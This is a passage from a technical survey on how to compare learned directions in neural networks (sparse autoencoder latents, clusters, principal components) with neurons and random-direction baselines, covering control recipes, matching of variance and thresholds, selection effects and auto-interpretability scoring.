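| III: VGG16, contrast images from similar categories | 129 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second and third experiments were designed to stop participants from simply grouping similar images. If the top images showed birds, for example, the contrasting images were meant to show birds or related animals too. The learned directions kept their advantage under this control, but Colin and colleagues checked the trials by hand and judged that the control had only partly worked.

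A gap of four to nine percentage points is reliable at this sample size, but modest. Even the neurons scored well above chance, though without a comparison to random directions it's unclear how much of that score depends on the neurons being meaningful. A fair control would draw ten random directions for each neuron and pick one the same way Colin and colleagues picked from the ten learned directions.

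Colin and colleagues do provide a measure on which random directions are easy to place. They score how concentrated a learned direction *d* is on a few of the layer's *p* neurons:

H = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1).

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries and ‖d‖₂ is its length. A single neuron scores 1, and a direction spread evenly over all neurons scores 0. The learned directions averaged 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. An isotropic random direction would score about 0.2, because the ratio of its two norms is about 0.8√p. The learned directions are therefore closer to the neuron axes than random ones are, though still far from any single neuron. This may be partly because neurons that are rarely active would get small weights in any direction fitted to the activations.

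The choice of basis also affects comparisons between networks. With learned directions, ResNet50 was significantly more interpretable than VGG16, but with neurons there was no significant difference.

*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020, rewritten in 2025) compared neurons with principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Because they are perpendicular, principal components also form a rotated basis, but the data determine the rotation. For each direction, 22 participants saw a sequence of images running from one end of the axis to the other, once in order and once shuffled, and had to pick the version with a coherent progression. On average, they did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer of AlexNet.

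A well-chosen rotation away from the neurons can therefore make a layer easier to interpret. But success at the task may depend more on a direction's variance than on its meaning. Dey and colleagues compared the highest-variance components with the highest-variance neurons, and the top component always has at least as much variance as any neuron. Images change more visibly along a high-variance direction. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, 42 components account for 80% of the variance, while the same share takes 2,782 neurons. A basis with equal variance in every direction would need about 3,280, so by this measure the neurons are much closer to an even spread than to the principal components. Adding high-variance random directions to the user study would show whether variance alone makes a sequence easy to order.

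*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), an earlier version of the work, tested methods for learning directions on a problem with a known answer. It used a bank of 28 artificial edge filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase, and checked whether each method recovered those three properties. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, recovered all three. Principal component analysis missed angle, and non-negative matrix factorisation, which Colin and colleagues used to learn their directions, recovered none. A method can evidently suit one layer and fail on another, so learned directions shouldn't be treated as a single baseline.

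O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, took the 100 images that most activated a neuron, grouped them by similarity in activation space, and averaged each group to get a direction. One neuron that responded to both apples and sports gave a separate direction for each. Eight participants then viewed images from one direction with an intruder from another, and identified the intruder every time. This perfect score is less informative than it looks, because each direction was the average of a group of similar images, so its top images were likely to be similar. The test also didn't include neurons or random directions for comparison.

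### Replacing people with measures of image similarity

Human studies are slow and expensive, which limits how many bases they can cover. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced the participants with an *interpretability index*, the average similarity between the five images that most strongly activate a direction. They mostly measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares how a trained vision network responds to two images.

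Klindt and colleagues validated the measure using earlier human data from the same kind of two-choice task that Colin and colleagues later adapted. A simple model chose whichever new image was closer to the unit's top images according to LPIPS. Its agreement with people was highest in the early layers of a ResNet50, at 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Klindt and colleagues therefore applied the index only to an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

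They compared the layer's 256 neurons with directions from several learning methods. K-means, which sorts activation vectors into clusters and takes each cluster's centre as a direction, scored best. Its directions scored higher than the neurons and averaged −0.0159, against −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder, in arbitrary units where higher is better. K-means directions also scored higher than neurons when the similarity measure was average colour or the image's class, and the gain was largest for colour.

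This measure suits K-means unusually well, because K-means groups images that the network represents similarly, and the measure gives high scores to directions whose top images another network represents similarly. Klindt and colleagues also found that clusters scored higher than neurons in untrained networks, where neurons are random combinations of their inputs. At least part of the advantage must therefore come from the images, the architecture or the clustering, and a comparison with neurons in a trained network can't separate that part from what the network has learned.

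Their experiment on pairs of neurons comes closest to a rotation. They put two neurons on the same scale, added their activations, and compared the index of the sum with that of the better neuron. The sum corresponds to a direction midway between the two neuron axes. Most sums scored lower, but we should expect that even if the neuron axes had no special status. If all three scores were independent draws from the same distribution, the sum would lose to the better neuron two times out of three. The result would favour the neuron basis if the sums won clearly less than a third of the time.

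These findings can be safely combined into a single ranking, with learned directions above neurons and neurons above random directions, only if the measures agree with one another. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this on sparse autoencoders for vision, using 27 combinations of autoencoder, image encoder and dataset. One of their measures scores how similar a latent's activating images are. Another is an auto-interpretability score, for which a language model writes an explanation of the latent from captions of image patches and then predicts the latent's activity on other images. The two scores did not correlate, so a basis that scores higher than another on image similarity may score lower on prediction.

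Chiaburu and colleagues also checked the auto-interpretability score with a control in which they shuffled the captions. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.35 with the true activations when the captions were correct and −0.01 when they were shuffled, so the captions carry information about what activates the latents. A random direction could pass this check too, because shuffling would also separate its captions from its activations.

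## How a random direction is drawn and what it must be matched on

Bau and colleagues drew their rotation so that each new axis was equally likely to point in any direction. Other ways of drawing a random direction can give very different baselines, because activations usually vary far more along some directions than others.

### Five recipes

Each recipe below ends by normalising a vector, which means dividing it by its length.

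1. Isotropic: draw *d* independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and normalise.
2. Covariance-matched: from a large sample of activation vectors, compute the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each neuron varies and how much each pair varies together. Draw a vector from the normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance Σ, and normalise.
3. Difference of real activations: pick two inputs at random, subtract one activation vector from the other, and normalise.
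4. Feature mixture: pick *N* latents of an SAE at random, add their decoder columns with random weights, and normalise.
5. Altered dictionary: take all the learned directions, and either apply one random rotation to the whole set or shuffle the entries within each direction. Normalise if necessary.

The first recipe works only if the coordinates are drawn from a normal distribution. If each coordinate were uniform between −1 and 1, the vectors would point disproportionately toward the corners of a cube.

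| Recipe | Structure it keeps | Structure it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | none but the length | everything about the data and the network |
| Covariance-matched | the tendency to point where activations vary most | clusters, rare spikes and any other shape that Σ does not capture |
| Difference of real activations | the same tendency, plus the clusters and spikes | single features, since each difference mixes those of two inputs |
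| Feature mixture | the part of the space where learned features lie | the individual learned directions |
| Rotated dictionary | the number of directions and the angles between them | their relation to the data and to the neurons |
| Shuffled entries | how far each direction concentrates on a few neurons | which neurons those are |

The second and third recipes are closely related. The difference between two independent activation vectors has covariance 2Σ, and normalising removes the factor of 2. The subtraction also removes the average activation, which matters because raw activations tend to point in similar directions. In one model in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), two random text activations from the middle layers have an average cosine of 0.75.

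Both activations in the third recipe should come from inputs other than the one under study. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, pushed an activation towards another real activation, along x_other − x_base. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, point out that this direction contains the negative of the original activation. If x_other and x_base are perpendicular and equally long, the direction's cosine with −x_base is 0.71, so the push largely erases the original activation. This makes it unfair to compare the push with one along an SAE latent's direction, which need not erase anything. They instead use the difference between two unrelated activations, either real or drawn from a normal distribution with the right covariance. Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier post saying that he is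 less confident in its results on sensitive directions.

Researchers can also randomise an SAE's training data. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on normally distributed noise with the same covariance as a layer's activations. On a layer of the vision model SigLIP, these SAEs left 10.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 9.6% for SAEs trained on the real activations. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE captures any structure beyond the covariance.

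Another of Li's controls reassigns the encoder rows and biases among the latents of a trained SAE but keeps the decoder directions fixed. Each latent then writes the same direction but fires on different inputs. Ablating the altered latent never reproduced the effect of ablating the original. A control matched only on direction therefore leaves out the inputs a latent fires on, which also define it.

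### Angles between random directions

Random directions often lie close together in two or three dimensions, but almost never in a thousand. If we rotate the axes so that the first of two isotropic random directions is (1, 0, …, 0), the cosine between them is the first entry of the second direction. The squares of that direction's *d* entries add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each has mean 1/*d*. By symmetry the cosine has mean 0, so its standard deviation is 1/√*d*.

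The residual stream in Google's Gemma-2-2B has width *d* = 2304, so the cosine between two random directions in it has a standard deviation of 1/√*d* = 1/48, or about 0.02. Even a cosine of 0.1 between two learned directions is almost five standard deviations from zero, the average for random directions.

By the same formula, an isotropic direction usually overlaps very little with any particular feature. The square of their cosine is the share of the direction's squared length that lies along the feature, and it averages 1/2304. A feature mixture overlaps much more with the features in it. If it combines *N* perpendicular features with equal weights, its cosine with each is 1/√*N*, or 0.71 for two features and 0.1 for a hundred.

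### When activations are far from spherical

Suppose a layer has 100 dimensions, and its activations have variance 50 along one axis and 0.5 along each of the other 99. For a direction *v* whose entry on the long axis is v₁, the variance of the activations along *v* is

50 v₁² + 0.5 (1 − v₁²) = 0.5 + 49.5 v₁².

For an isotropic direction, v₁² averages 1/100, so the variance averages about 1. For a covariance-matched direction, the entry on the long axis before normalising is √50 times a standard normal number *z*, and the squares of the other 99 entries add up to about 49.5. This gives

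v₁² ≈ 50z² / (50z² + 49.5).

Averaged over *z*, v₁² is about 0.35 and the variance is about 17.5.

| Variance along the direction | Average | Lowest tenth is below | Median | Highest tenth is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Covariance-matched | 17.5 | 1.3 | 16 | 37 |

A learned direction with variance 10 would have higher variance than almost every isotropic draw, but lower variance than the median covariance-matched draw. On any measure that rises with variance, it would score above the isotropic control even if it represented nothing meaningful. SAEs are trained to reduce squared error, which directly rewards covering high-variance directions.

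Activations in real models can be more lopsided than this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the share of variance along the first principal component in the middle layers of ten language models. It was 78% in Gemma-2-2B, 97% in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. They attribute this concentration to *massive activations*, which are very large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions.

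In such layers, covariance matching also fails as a control. With 97% of the variance on one axis, about half of all covariance-matched draws would have a cosine beyond ±0.96 with that axis. Twenty draws would mostly be near-copies of one direction, some with the sign reversed. Leaving out the first token of each text cuts the share of variance on the top axis from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, which solves the problem there, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan remove the first principal component from the activations before training their SAEs. Doing the same before estimating Σ would let the random draws vary across the remaining directions.

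Neuroscientists met the same problem earlier, but there an isotropic control would have made the opposite error, by making a real effect look like chance. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* (Elsayed et al., 2016) compared the ten main dimensions of monkeys' neural activity while they prepared to reach with the ten main dimensions while they moved, and found that the two sets were nearly perpendicular. Isotropic draws would give a similar result, since ten random dimensions out of 100 capture only a tenth of the variance on average. Elsayed and colleagues drew their random dimensions from the covariance of the data instead, and these overlapped more than the real ones did, which showed that the near-perpendicularity was more than chance.

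### Heimersheim's objection to plain random directions

The choice of recipe came up in the comments on *Feature targeted LLC estimation distinguishes SAE features*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post compares 500 SAE latents from GPT-2 small with 500 random directions, all of length 1. It estimates the local learning coefficient of each, which is roughly the number of network parameters that effectively matter to a direction's values. The estimates averaged 61 for the latents and 22 for the random directions, and a single cut-off misclassified four of the 1,000.

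Heimersheim liked the approach but expected random directions to be "a weak baseline", because the covariance of activations is very non-uniform. He and Mendel had found GPT-2 much less sensitive to isotropic perturbations than to covariance-matched ones. Another commenter, Hoagy, asked whether the average of several latents would look different from a single latent, since the latents might all lie in an interesting part of the space without any one direction being meaningful. Heimersheim supported this idea and also suggested directions towards other real activations as an alternative.

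If single latents beat isotropic directions but tie with averages of latents, the SAE has found the right region, and there is no evidence that it has found the right directions within it. Differences of real activations don't depend on any SAE, so comparing latents with them can show whether the SAE adds anything to the raw data. Averages of latents and differences of activations may both contain real features, so a tie with either is harder to interpret than a tie with isotropic directions. The post reports neither comparison, so its gap of 61 to 22 shows that latents differ from isotropic directions but not which of their properties is responsible.

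### What else has to match

The recipe fixes only where a random direction points, and the rest of the experiment has to match too.

In steering experiments, a longer vector has a larger effect, so a random vector that is too short makes the learned one look special. Researchers usually give both the same length, but even then one may disturb the model far more than the other. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measure the disturbance on unrelated prompts with the KL divergence, which compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after the push. For a small push of length *c* along *v*, it is approximately

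½ c² vᵀF v,

where the matrix *F* describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction. If vᵀF v is four times as large for the learned direction as for a random one, the random vector must be twice as long to cause the same disturbance. Luo and colleagues adjust the length of every vector until the divergence falls between 0.09 and 0.11.

Adding a vector can also change the length of the activation. In some of their runs, Heimersheim and Mendel avoid this by rotating the activation towards the direction while keeping its length fixed. *Finding features in Transformers* (2026) does the same when it compares random, SAE and difference-of-means directions.

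Comparisons of when a unit is active need matching thresholds, because a latent has a cut-off below which it is inactive and a direction alone does not. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* (2023) notes that the bias an SAE learns is almost always negative, which removes small values that amount to noise. To check whether the bias explained the SAE's advantage in auto-interpretability scores, the post added a negative bias and a ReLU to random directions and neurons, and also tested the learned directions without their bias.

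Using the same threshold for every direction doesn't make their activity rates comparable. If the values along a direction are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance λ, the probability that their absolute value exceeds a threshold τ is 2Φ(−τ/√λ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses this formula to show that higher variance alone is enough to raise activity at a fixed threshold. With τ = 2, a direction with variance 1 is active on 5% of inputs, while one with variance 17.5 is active on 63%.

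*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used a random dictionary as wide as its SAE, which had 131,072 latents. A single global threshold brought the average number of active units close to the SAE's (the two averages were 122.6 and 127.8). But the random dictionary's median was only 50, and 11% of its units never fired on the calibration sample. Setting a separate threshold for each random direction would fix this. If a latent fires on 1% of inputs, its control's threshold can be set so that the control fires on the top 1% of its own values. Another option is to use other latents with similar firing rates as controls, as *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) does.

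For ablation, the random direction must have about the same variance as the learned one. In the 100-dimensional layer, ablating an isotropic direction removes about 1% of the total variance, and ablating a covariance-matched one removes about 17.5%. If a learned direction with variance 10 does more damage than an isotropic one, that may be because ablating it removes more of the activation. One remedy is to draw many directions and keep those with nearly the right variance. About one covariance-matched draw in 20 has a variance between 9 and 11, but almost no isotropic draw does. When the learned object is a subspace, the control also needs the same number of dimensions. *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* applies this rule to recordings from the visual cortex, since extra dimensions could carry extra information.

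### Selection and search

Researchers often search through an SAE for the latent that best fits a concept. The best of many directions scores well above average even if all of them are random. If scores are normally distributed across random directions, the expected top score rises with the number tried.

| Random directions tried | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
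| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 70,000 | 4.3 |

The best of 70,000 SAE latents could score more than four standard deviations above a typical random direction even if the SAE had learned nothing relevant. In 2,304 dimensions, the best of 70,000 isotropic random directions has a cosine of about 0.09 with any given feature, while the cosine for a single random direction typically has a magnitude of 0.02. A fair control is the best of as many random directions as there were latents, selected with the same data and the same rule.

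Testing the winners on held-out data removes only the advantage that comes from noise in the selection data. Some random directions overlap more with the concept than others, and that advantage carries over to held-out data. The control therefore needs the same number of attempts even when the final test uses held-out data.

Choosing the layer and steering strength is also a search. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, first scanned the whole model, then tested each steering direction at nine layers and eight nonzero strengths. If those 72 settings gave independent random scores, the best would be about 2.4 standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring settings give similar results, so the true figure is smaller. Raj chose the settings on validation data, then froze them before measuring the effect on new examples, which removes the part of the advantage due to noise.

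Raj tested random directions only at the layer and strength chosen for the learned direction, without a separate search for each. This is a fair test of whether an arbitrary push at that setting would have the same effect. Measuring how well a random direction could do with equal tuning would require searching for the best setting for each one.

### Controls that come too close

A control that is matched too strictly can end up containing the direction under test. Luo and colleagues studied a difference-of-means direction built from pairs of examples, one showing a behaviour and one not. The direction is the average of the differences within each pair. Their strictest control randomly flips the sign of each difference before averaging, which keeps the examples and the method but scrambles the labels.

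If all the dᵢ pointed in exactly the same direction, flipping their signs could only change the length of their average or reverse it, so after normalisation the "random" direction would be the original or its opposite. The real dᵢ were partly aligned. Luo and colleagues drew 320 directions of each kind in Qwen3-14B and computed their cosines with the learned direction.

| Control | Standard deviation of the cosine | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
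|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% |
| Random within the top eight principal components | 0.338 | 8% |
| Signs flipped at random | 0.577 | 25% |

The isotropic figure matches 1/√*d* for this model's 5,120 dimensions. The middle figure implies that most of the learned direction lies in the eight-dimensional subspace, because random directions in that subspace would give 1/√8, or 0.354, if the learned direction lay wholly inside it.

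More pairs wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because the spread depends mainly on how much of a typical dᵢ lies along the average. Luo and colleagues argue that the sign-flipping test can still be valid despite the overlap, but that the overlap limits which alternatives the test can rule out. If a learned direction scores about the same as the flipped ones, it may be unrelated to the labels, or many of the flipped ones may be nearly identical to it. They recommend publishing the distribution of cosines between the control directions and the learned one, which requires no more model runs.

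### Reporting many draws

A single random direction can have a sizeable effect by chance. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used one random direction as a control for steering a story-writing model. At one steering strength, it shifted the study's main outcome by −6.6 percentage points relative to no steering (95% confidence interval −11.2 to −1.9). The paper calls this single draw a limited control, because the interval covers only variation between outputs for the same direction, not variation between random directions.

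With *B* random directions, the result can be a percentile. Count how many of them do at least as well as the learned direction, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

The added 1 counts the learned direction as one of the draws, so *p* can never be zero. Some studies leave it out. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, for example, uses the plain fraction of 1,000 random subspaces, and with that many draws the difference is negligible.

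The number of random directions drawn limits how small a *p*-value the comparison can give. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors and reports the spread across them. Five draws can show whether an average effect depends on the draw, but the smallest possible *p* is 1/6. Raj used 20 directions per control, for a minimum *p* of 1/21, or 0.048. Beating all 20 cannot establish that a direction is in the top 2.5%, which would take at least 39 draws, and Raj treats the comparison with the 97.5th percentile as descriptive only.

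Testing against several controls requires even more draws. Luo and colleagues wanted significance at the 1% level against three kinds of random direction, with a correction that triples the smallest *p*. With 100 draws of each kind, the smallest possible corrected *p* would have been 3/101, or about 0.03, so they used 320. The learned direction beat all 320 isotropic draws, for a corrected *p* of 0.009.

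A percentile doesn't show how large the gap is, so the learned direction's effect should appear beside the average and spread of the random directions' effects. The formula also assumes that the draws are independent, and even independent draws may vary little. In a layer like GPT-2's, 320 covariance-matched directions would nearly all lie along the first principal component, so a small *p* would show little more than that the learned direction had a larger effect than that one axis.

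## Explanation scores for neurons, random directions and learned features

The tests on images mostly relied on people, which limits them to a few hundred directions. An SAE can have more than a hundred thousand latents, so researchers usually use language models instead. One model explains when a unit is active, and a second model uses the explanation to predict the unit's activity on other text. The *auto-interpretability score* measures how good those predictions are. This method requires only a value for each token, so it works for a neuron, a latent or a random direction. It is also a harder test than captioning top examples, because a caption that fits a few similar examples may still give poor predictions on other text.

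### How the scoring works

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. Cunningham and colleagues adapted it to SAEs and random directions. Their version has four steps.

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of a collection of web text. Record the unit's value on every token, and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
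2. Pick the 20 fragments with the highest activity. Show five of them to GPT-4, along with the values, and ask for a short explanation of when the unit is active.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the unit's value on each token of ten new fragments. Five come from the rest of the top 20, and five are random fragments in which the unit's value varies.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and true values over all 640 tokens.

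If *a* is the true value on a token, *â* the prediction, and *ā* and *m* their averages, the score is

r = Σ (a − ā)(â − m) / √( Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (â − m)² ).

For example, suppose the explanation is "days of the week" and the text is "We met on Monday and left Friday". If the true values are (0, 0, 1, 8, 0, 2, 6) and the predictions are (0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 10), the correlation is 0.96. Halving every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the values.

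Bills and colleagues also tried replacing the neuron's true activity with the predicted activity while the model runs, and measuring how much the output changes (described in Atkinson and Feucht's 2024 seminar notes, *Automated Interpretability*). The score is 1 if the output stays the same, and 0 if it changes as much as it would with the neuron held at its average activity. This test takes too much compute for routine use, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

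Explanation scores depend heavily on which text fragments are used. Random fragments represent ordinary text, but a unit that fires on one token in 10,000 would never fire in 94% of random 640-token samples. Adding top fragments guarantees some activity to predict. However, according to *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024), the resulting "top-and-random" score penalises predictions that are too low more than those that are too high, so it tends to accept overly broad explanations.

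Newer pipelines replace the correlation with a classification task. In *detection*, a language model reads the explanation and decides which examples contain tokens that activate the unit. In *fuzzing*, the language model sees examples with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the explanation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced both tasks, which are much cheaper than predicting every token. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, estimates that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

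The vast majority of neuron explanations scored poorly on the original test. Bills and colleagues explained all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and according to OpenAI's summary of the work, just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, had an explanation scoring 0.8 or more.

### A search for explainable directions

If neurons are poor units because they mix several features, other directions in the same layer might be easier to explain. Bills and colleagues searched for such directions from random starting points. Atkinson and Feucht describe each round of the search as having two steps. First, GPT-4 explained the current direction and predicted its activity from the explanation. Then Bills and colleagues held those predictions fixed and adjusted the direction to raise the correlation between its predicted and actual activity.

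With the predictions fixed, the best possible direction is the one that linear regression would give:

v ∝ Σ⁻¹ c.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and *c* is the vector of covariances between each neuron's activations and the predictions. Each round therefore moves the direction towards the best linear readout of what GPT-4 has just described.

In layer 10, the directions found by the search had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search result also scored higher than about 98.5% of the neurons.

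Only the search's starting points were random, so its score is not a score for random directions. The comparison with neurons also favours the search, because it optimised its directions for the same score used to judge them. The experiment shows that the layer contains directions far easier to explain than its neurons, but not that the network uses them.

### Learned features against random directions

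SAE training doesn't use explanation scores, so the same test can evaluate the resulting directions more fairly. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The stream has 512 dimensions, and the SAEs in their main comparison had twice as many latents. In each layer, they scored 150 learned features and 150 of each of four alternatives: the stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal components, and directions from independent component analysis (ICA).

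The learned features had much higher average scores than all four alternatives in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the last layer they scored barely higher than the alternatives.

Many learned features are hard to explain, even in an early layer. These are the first five latents for layer 1, in the SAE's arbitrary order.

| GPT-4's explanation | Score |
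|---|---|
| parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| the letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| the number "5", with weaker activity on personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

Their average is 0.31. For the second latent, the predictions ran slightly opposite to the true activity.

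We should expect random directions to score low if each one blends many features. Sums of many small contributions tend towards a normal distribution, so the direction's value stays near its average on most tokens and rarely stands out on any particular kind of text. A direction that matches one rare feature has a value near zero almost everywhere and occasional large spikes, which are much easier to describe. Cunningham and colleagues found some support for this. Among learned features, the score correlated weakly and positively with two measures of how lopsided and spiky the activity is. ICA, which looks for directions whose values are far from normally distributed, also scored highest of the four alternatives.

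Heimersheim objects that plain random directions are a weak baseline because activations vary so little along them, but low variance alone is unlikely to explain why they scored badly. Among the learned features in the same analysis, variance had a correlation of only 0.02 with the score. The learned features also beat the principal components, which include the directions of highest variance. A covariance-matched random direction would still have been useful.

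The lead may be shrinking because SAEs find worse directions in later layers or because the scoring fails there. Cunningham and colleagues note that later features may be more complex, and may be better described by their effects on the output than by the text that activates them. The explainer saw only that text. Language models of the time also struggled with patterns that depended on the previous or next token.

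### Does the cut-off explain the lead?

The forum post described in the previous section, which was published before the paper, gave neurons and random directions a negative bias and a ReLU like those of an SAE latent. The test used the second MLP layer of Pythia-70M, with 2,048 neurons and an SAE with 2,048 latents, and scored 40 to 150 units of each kind.

Adding a bias did not noticeably change the top-and-random scores of random directions. Learned features without their bias still scored clearly higher than neurons and random directions. Most of their advantage must therefore come from the learned directions themselves.

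Without the bias, the explanations of learned features were almost useless on random fragments. The bias seems to have two opposing effects on the combined score. It removes noise, which makes activity within a fragment easier to predict. But the test uses only random fragments in which the unit is active, and a unit with this cut-off is active on fewer kinds of text. Its random fragments are therefore more like its top fragments, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

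Cunningham and colleagues later ran a similar check on principal components and ICA directions, allowing only as many to be active on each input as are active on average in an SAE. This closed at most a small part of the gap.

The scoring procedure skips any unit whose value varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments. In MLP layers, many SAE latents never fired, and in a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score. The SAE's average therefore excludes many of its latents, while the average for random directions includes almost every direction. The problem is much smaller in the residual stream, where even dictionaries with four latents per dimension had few dead latents.

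The number of units scored also affects how strong a baseline appears. In the forum post, about the first 30 of the 2,048 principal components tended to be highly interpretable, but the later ones were no better than neurons. Principal components would therefore have looked like a much stronger baseline in a study that scored only the first 30 than in one that scored 150.

### How mixing fragments hid the learned features' lead

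In the forum post's results for layer 2 of the residual stream, learned features scored no higher on average than the stream's coordinates, and the coordinates scored clearly higher than random directions. Both results were unexpected because the architecture gives the stream no preferred axes. But when the author scored the top fragments and the random fragments separately, the learned features outperformed every baseline on both.

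The reason is that a coordinate of the stream can stay high throughout a fragment. For example, some coordinates were high in passages made up mostly of numbers. An explanation such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" is enough to distinguish those passages from random text, which produces a high correlation even if the explanation doesn't indicate which tokens within a passage have the highest values.

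A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. It uses five top fragments and five random ones, each with 64 tokens.

| | Stream coordinate | Learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each top fragment | around 10 on every token | 10 on three tokens, 0 on the rest |
| True values in each random fragment | around 3 on every token | 2 on one token, 0 on the rest |
| Predictions | the right average for each fragment, the same on every token | 10 on three tokens of each top fragment, two of them correct; 0 elsewhere |
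| Correlation within fragments | 0 | 0.65 |
| Top-and-random score | 0.87 | 0.65 |

The coordinate's values scatter around 10 or 3 with a standard deviation of 2. The predictions capture none of that scatter but still score 0.87. The learned feature scores lower, although its explanation identifies most of the right tokens.

Chen (2026) gives the exact relation in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*:

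r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂.

Here r_w is the correlation within fragments, and r_b is the correlation between the fragments' true and predicted averages. The share of the variance in true values that lies between fragments is η², and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. For the stream coordinate, η is 0.87 and the predictions vary only between fragments, so η̂ is 1. The first term is then zero, and the score is 0.87. For the learned feature, η is only 0.14, so predicting only the fragments' averages, even perfectly, would give a score of 0.14.

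This weakness also affects the original neuron scores. OpenAI's published data lists each neuron's top fragments first. Chen tried a rule that predicts activity on the first five fragments and none on the rest, without reading the explanation or the text. On 400 neurons, the rule's predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activity, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. This is not a fair test of GPT-4's skill, because Chen chose the rule after seeing the data and GPT-4 did not know the order of the fragments. But it shows that a predictor that knows only which fragments are the top ones can score higher than GPT-4 did using the explanations.

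Cunningham and colleagues checked their results using only random fragments. All the scores fell, but the learned features still consistently beat the baselines, especially in the early layers. Mixing the two kinds of fragment therefore does not explain the learned features' lead over random directions in this model. They also found the stream's coordinates no more interpretable than random directions.

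### Learned features against neurons

Bricken and colleagues compared learned features with the MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, which are a stronger baseline than residual stream coordinates. They used an SAE with 4,096 latents and left out 460 that were dead or almost never active.

The researchers trusted human judgement more than any automated measure, so one of them, Adam Jermyn, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. To avoid relying on the examples that activated each unit most strongly, they divided its activity, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from across the range. Jermyn interpreted each unit using these examples and the output tokens that the unit made more likely. He then scored individual intervals out of 14, based on how well they fitted the interpretation, how confident he was in it, how specific it was, and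 whether the output tokens made sense.

One rater scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form any hypothesis. The sample was limited, as was the use of a single rater, and intervals from the same unit are not independent, but a gap of 12 points out of a possible 14 is hard to attribute to chance. Blinding may have been imperfect, because an SAE feature typically fires on far fewer tokens than a neuron, which the rater could have noticed.

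The interpretations fitted intervals with high activity better than those with low activity. This may mean that the learned directions are slightly misaligned with real features. A latent at a small angle to a real feature will respond strongly to that feature but also weakly to other things.

The automated tests were consistent with the ratings. Anthropic's language model Claude explained each unit and predicted its activity on 60 short examples, half of them from across the activity range. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was significantly higher for features than for neurons. In another test, Claude used the same explanations to judge whether the unit promotes a given output token. The unit promoted half the tokens, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

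| | Correct on output tokens | Above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Learned features | 74% | 24 points |
| Neurons | 58% | 8 points |

This test is informative because neither the SAE's training nor the explanations used the output tokens. If an explanation based on what activates a feature also predicts the feature's effect on the output, it describes something about the model's computation and not only about the text.

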